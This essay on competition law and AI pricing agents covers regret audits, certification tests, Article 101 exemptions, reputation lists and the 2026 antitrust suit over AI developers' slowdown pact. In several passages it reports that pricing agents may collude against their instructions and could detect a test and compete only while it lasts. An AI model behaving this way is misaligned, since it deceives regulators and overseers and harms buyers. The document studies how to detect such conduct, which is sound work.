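A regulator investigating a real market usually can't copy it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses the data a pricing algorithm records while it works. They consider reading the source code inadequate because it is expensive, may expose trade secrets and explains little about a neural network. They also consider simulated tests inadequate, because the tests can't cover every situation and a program might behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

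The audit measures how much more a seller could have earned by changing its prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. For each price the seller used, the regulator looks at all the periods when the seller charged that price and finds the replacement price that would have earned the most over those periods. The average extra profit from these replacements is the seller's calibrated regret.

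A competitive seller has almost no regret, because it already charges the most profitable price given what its rivals charge. In the standard simulated market, if two sellers charge $1.81, either could have earned $3.90 more by charging $1.63, so each has regret of at least that much per period. If both charge the competitive price of $1.47, their regret is zero.

For each price a seller charges, the regulator checks whether a different price would have earned more. It checks each price separately because a seller may know something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66. Its rival can recognise customers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The rival couldn't earn more by charging everyone the same price, so it would pass a test that checked only for that. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 instead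 of 0.66, and the audit detects this.

The records show sales only at the price the seller charged. To estimate sales at other prices, the audit requires the seller to choose its prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If the seller charged $1.63 when it had a 5% chance of doing so, the regulator counts the resulting sales twenty times, to stand in for the periods when it charged something else.

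The first version works only if the seller sometimes tries every possible price, which would rule out a shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that requirement. For a price the seller never tried, the refined test assumes the result that makes the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data. For example, it can't assume that a shop would sell more at $1.60 than it sold at $1.55. The seller passes if its regret is low even on that assumption.

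The audit doesn't penalise cooperation as such. Two sellers could share vans, lower their prices by part of the saving and still pass, as long as each charged the most profitable price given the other's price and the regulator used the lower cost in the audit.

The audit's biggest weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. If the regulator knows only a range, it passes any seller whose regret would be low at some cost within that range. Two sellers with a true cost of $1 who both charge $1.81 would pass if the range included $1.39, because their prices would look perfectly competitive at that cost. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning programs, which failed the audit when the range was narrow and passed when it was wide. They suggest that the regulator investigate which costs are reasonable, much as a US court examines a particular market under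 the rule of reason.

The audit may also need a lot of data. The 2024 paper's formula for how many periods are enough gives about 6.8 billion for ten possible prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 5% of the highest price. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit might need far fewer periods, but a shop that changes its prices hourly records fewer than 9,000 a year.

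Some sellers would fail the audit without having colluded. In the model of Melbourne's petrol market, the station that couldn't see its rival's price charged 112 cents but would have earned more at 109, so it would fail. A seller whose algorithm is bad at pricing would fail too. Hartline and colleagues accept this second kind of failure because algorithms with low regret already exist and any seller could adopt one. The audit would still be stricter than the law is with human managers, who may consider a rival's likely reaction when they set a price.

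### Certifying agents before they set prices

Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass a test before they make any market decisions. They argue that an agent may charge high prices even when its instructions tell it not to collude, which leaves a court with no evidence that the firm intended anything. They set out principles for a certificate and leave the full design to others:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them.
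- Agents must price close to the competitive level, because a low collusion index alone isn't enough.
- Each agent faces copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and extra instructions or further training void it.

The second principle would catch the agents that charged $2.07 and scored 0.01. The fourth principle may be too narrow, because Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on how often agents set them and what market history the agents see. A certificate should specify those as well.

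Simulated markets may be too simple to predict what agents will do in real ones. Riemer and colleagues respond that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and competitors who stay the same for years. Their argument is a fair reason to test agents, but a regulator can't use it to decide what score should count as a pass.

Another objection is that people may lawfully match a rival's price, so a certificate would hold software to a higher standard than people. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and agents remove that difficulty. The evidence for this is mixed. Petrol retailers in Perth learned to coordinate within three years, while most of the language-model agents that Tran and Yu tested didn't punish price cuts at all.

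Critics might also prefer to monitor agents after firms start using them. Riemer and colleagues answer that high prices can have innocent causes, so a regulator who sees only the outcome can't tell whether to blame the agents. This is a serious problem for prosecutions, but a less serious one for a UK market investigation, which can impose remedies without proving that anyone colluded.

Certification would also take a lot of testing. Twenty runs of the default agents gave an index of 0.44, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take roughly 150 runs, and the tester would have to repeat them for each type of counterpart and each number of sellers. Developers release new models every few months, and each would need a new certificate.

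An agent might detect the test and compete only while it lasts. Riemer and colleagues suggest examining the model's activations for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. A regulator could also run Hartline's audit on certified agents once they are in use, since that audit relies on prices charged to real customers.

The proposal has no test for refused cooperation, so an agent that ignored its competitors' messages and priced competitively could pass. Adding the paired tasks would let a regulator set a limit on refused cooperation too.

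The researchers did show that an agent could meet the pricing standard. By adjusting the model's internal activations as it wrote, they lowered the average price to $1.49 and the index to 0.01. Adjusting them in the opposite direction raised the index to 0.78. A firm could make such a change after its agent had passed, so the regulator would also need a way to check that the agent setting prices is the one it certified.

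## What excluded parties are owed

A test can measure how much an arrangement harms third parties, but it can't determine which of them have a right to object or claim compensation. Under competition law, the answer differs for buyers, rivals, workers and the wider public.

| Third party | Example of harm | Main protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Two grocers' agents fix delivery fees | A ban on the agreement, and damages | US federal law normally compensates only direct buyers |
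| Rivals | A van-sharing group shuts out a third grocer | Access on fair terms, if rivals need the vans to compete | No protection from losing customers to a better service |
| Suppliers and workers | Agents agree on the most that firms will pay couriers | The same ban as for prices | EU cases about pay and hiring are recent |
| Wider public | Shared vans crowd a residential street | Usually none | Noise and fumes fall outside the market for deliveries |

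Buyers have the strongest position. In the EU, anyone who loses money because of a cartel can claim full compensation, even if they bought through a shop or a wholesaler. In *Kone* (2014), the Court of Justice extended this to customers of firms outside a cartel of lift makers, because outsiders can also charge more when a cartel keeps prices high. In the United States, successful plaintiffs receive three times their loss. A family that buys chicken from a supermarket normally can't sue the meat processors under federal law, but many states allow such claims.

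Rivals have a claim if an arrangement excludes them, but not if it makes their competitors better. In *Brunswick* (1977), owners of bowling alleys complained that a large company had bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim because their losses came from more competition.

Collusion among buyers can harm suppliers and workers. The Supreme Court held in 1948 that sugar refiners had broken the Sherman Act by fixing the prices they paid beet growers. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for agreeing not to hire each other's staff.

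The wider public mostly benefits from competition law indirectly, when its interests happen to match those of buyers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. People who lived beside busy roads were worse off too, but the case rested on the harm to competition between carmakers.

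### The four conditions for an exemption

Firms that rely on the Article 101 exemption have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. Higher profit from selling less doesn't count as the improvement the first condition requires.

The second condition is that consumers, including business customers, receive a fair share of the benefit. Under the Commission's guidance, a fair share means that the agreement leaves buyers of the affected product, as a group, no worse off.

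The third condition is that the restriction is indispensable. Suppose the two sellers in our example share vans, which cuts their unit cost to 4, and also agree to sell only 60 units between them. The price stays at 40, so buyers keep their surplus of 1,800 while the sellers earn 2,160. Buyers are no worse off, so the agreement might meet the second condition. It fails the third because the sellers could share vans without limiting sales, and the buyers' surplus would then be 2,048.

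The fourth condition is that competition survives in a substantial part of the market. Even a group that passes its savings on to customers today fails this condition if it leaves them no alternative, since it could stop passing the savings on later.

### Access to a protocol or a reputation list

A shared protocol can help everyone whose agents use it and shut out everyone else. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if any competitor can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and outsiders can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A small group may start the work alone to save time, as long as others can join at the main stages.

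For agents, permission to use the protocol may not be enough. Anyone can implement the A2A standard for free, but other agents must also be able to find the newcomer. If a group of delivery firms keeps the only directory of trusted agents, for example, that directory needs fair terms of access as much as the protocol does.

Open membership can also fail if one side recruits enough members to decide the vote. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a US fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes. The proposal to allow plastic lost 394 to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. Because a firm can copy an agent almost for free, a standards body should give votes to principals, not to individual agents.

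A reputation list needs stricter rules because its purpose is to treat some agents worse. Suppose ten wholesalers' agents share a list of customers that failed to pay. The list can meet the first two conditions if it reduces unpaid bills and honest customers get lower prices or smaller deposits. To meet the third, it should record the missed payment and its date, but not the customer's purchase volume or the discount the customer asked for. Entries should expire, and each wholesaler should decide for itself whether to supply a listed customer, since a joint refusal is a boycott. The fourth condition is hard to meet if the ten wholesalers supply almost the whole market.

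A firm on the list also needs a way to correct mistakes. In *Silver* (1963), the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable. An agent would be in a similar position if its bookings began failing everywhere on the same morning. Whoever runs the list should tell the agent's principal what the accusation is and let a person review it. They should also bar entries for conduct that helps buyers, such as undercutting a member's price. Otherwise, members could use the list to punish anyone who leaves a cartel.

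### Whose welfare should count

Competition authorities have mostly judged arrangements by their effect on buyers. Some economists prefer to add up everyone's gains and losses, including sellers' profits. Other critics want authorities to also consider workers, small rivals and the concentration of economic power. Lina Khan made an influential case for this in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) before chairing the FTC.

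Whether a scheme passes can depend on whose gains and losses count. In the three-seller version of our market, sharing vans earns the two partners an extra 288, buyers gain 207, and the outsider loses 126, for a total gain of 369. Suppose the scheme also costs delivery drivers 400 in pay that they can't replace elsewhere. It passes if only buyers count, but fails by 31 if everyone does.

Defenders of the narrower test argue that it is predictable and gives officials less room to favour whichever group lobbies hardest. It also makes it harder for a cartel to justify higher prices by pointing to a public benefit. Its drawback is that it leaves out people who lose a great deal but buy nothing from the firms involved.

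Regulators have faced this dispute in environmental cases. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, noting that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra purchase cost. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry firms to sell only chicken raised to better standards. It estimated that shoppers valued the improvements at €0.82 per kilogram, but that the plan would have raised the price by €1.46 per kilogram.

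The European Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society only to the extent that they reach the people who buy the product. Suppose hauliers' agents agree to use electric vans. This costs each customer £5 a month and gives them cleaner air worth £2, while other residents gain £10 per customer. The total benefit of £12 exceeds the £5 cost, but the agreement would fail under the guidelines because each customer loses £3.

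Austria and the Netherlands are more lenient. Since 2021, Austrian law has treated consumers as receiving a fair share of the benefit if the agreement contributes substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The Dutch authority announced in 2023 that it would not pursue certain environmental agreements even if they don't fully compensate buyers, as long as buyers get a noticeable part of the benefit. Neither country can override Article 101 for agreements that affect trade between EU members, so hauliers working across borders would still run a risk.

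### When weaker parties bargain together

Tenants and petrol buyers seldom negotiate as a group, partly because organising a group takes so much effort. Their AI agents could make organising much easier. But an agreement among buyers also affects third parties, the sellers who would receive less.

Whether joint bargaining by buyers harms sellers unfairly depends on what the sellers would earn under competition. Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of 10 act as a monopoly and charge 55. If their customers' agents bargain together and get the price down to 40, sales rise from 45 units to 60. The sellers lose only profit they had gained by colluding.

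Now suppose several grocers buy eggs from many small farms that compete with each other. Each box of eggs is worth 60 to a grocer. The number of boxes the farms supply equals the price, so they supply 30 boxes at a price of 30 and 60 boxes at a price of 60. If the grocers compete, they pay 60. If their agents bargain as one buyer, they do best by paying 30. The grocers then gain 900, but the farms lose 1,350 and sell half as many eggs. A fall in the amount traded is therefore a useful warning sign when buyers combine.

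EU competition law applies to businesses, so people whose agents jointly buy heating oil for their own homes fall outside Article 101. Businesses may also form purchasing groups, and the Commission considers these groups unlikely to cause problems if the members' combined market share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Rival grocers that buy together still need to avoid discussing their retail prices.

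Most legal systems also protect some weaker sellers. US law exempts unions and farmers' cooperatives from antitrust rules. The European Commission said in 2022 that it would tolerate collective bargaining by some self-employed people, such as couriers who work through digital platforms. Australia lets businesses with a turnover below A$10 million bargain together after filing a short notice.

Outside such exemptions, courts give little weight to sympathy for the weaker side. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court condemned this as price fixing in 1990, despite the argument that better pay would improve their clients' defence. A platform for collective agents would therefore have to check who its members are before letting them bargain, since the same software could serve couriers or the companies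 that hire them.

### Safety cooperation between AI developers

A recent dispute is about how far firms may restrict competition to protect the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei warned that commercial competition can worsen dangers such as the loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption.

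The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal the same day, 12 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money.

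The plaintiffs built their case on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they have no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company didn't need to wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. If courts accept that argument, firms will have less reason to raise legal doubts in public.

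*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Huamani quotes a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Sellers in a cartel have the same problem, since each will restrict its output only if the others do. An ordinary cartel's restraint harms outsiders, but supporters of restraint in AI development say outsiders would be harmed without it.

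Others doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

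Restraint also has supporters outside the companies that might profit from it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. A company's self-interest is a good reason to check its claims, but doesn't show they are false.

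The companies have several possible defences. Similar public statements don't necessarily amount to an agreement, and US law protects firms that jointly ask the government for new rules. Discussing how to test a model is also different from promising to delay one. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies made commitments to each other about pace.

If a court finds such an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that harm to competition should not be weighed against other kinds of benefit, warning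 that firms could otherwise use almost any social goal as an excuse.

The four EU conditions would give the companies a better chance to make their argument, although they don't apply in a Californian court. A catastrophe could harm nearly every subscriber, so the benefit would reach the buyers, unlike most of the benefit from the electric vans. The companies would still have to show that the danger is real, that slowing down reduces it, that a joint limit is indispensable, and that the limit leaves enough competition between the leading developers.

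Filters like those that suit the two grocers can solve only part of this problem. Developers can warn each other about a flaw in their safeguards without mentioning release dates, just as grocers can share vans without discussing fees. But a slowdown is an agreement about the thing the companies compete on, so no filter can separate the useful part from the harmful part.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If governments do grant a waiver, they could limit how long it lasts, for which the OECD's account of cooperation during the pandemic offers a precedent.

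A law that applied to every developer would make a private pact unnecessary, and legislators could weigh subscribers' interests against the public's. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though President Trump had already rejected the September calls for regulation. *Buist* is at an early stage, and there appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026.

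### Harms that competition law leaves out

An arrangement can hurt people without affecting competition. If the cheapest delivery route passes a school, two grocers' vans may both use it, and better coordination might only make the traffic worse. Competition law won't help the school, though planning and traffic rules might. In the Dutch chicken case, the animals' welfare counted only to the extent that shoppers said they would pay for it.

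The law also permits some losses that the people affected could fairly resent. Suppose grocers share delivery vans, which saves 900 customers in town £1 a month each but ends deliveries to 100 villagers who valued them at £4 a month more than they paid. Customers as a group gain £500 a month, so the scheme could meet Article 101's requirement that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, even though every villager loses. The Court of Justice accepted this focus on consumers as a group in *Asnef-Equifax*, where a shared credit register could help borrowers overall but leave some paying more or unable to borrow. The grocers could use part of their savings to run one village delivery a week, but Article 101 doesn't oblige them to.

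Small groups have even more freedom to exclude others. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court would not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. A small group of agents could likewise drop an honest firm because of a false entry on the group's list, and the firm might have no claim under competition law. The group should still tell the firm why it was dropped and correct any mistake in the entry.
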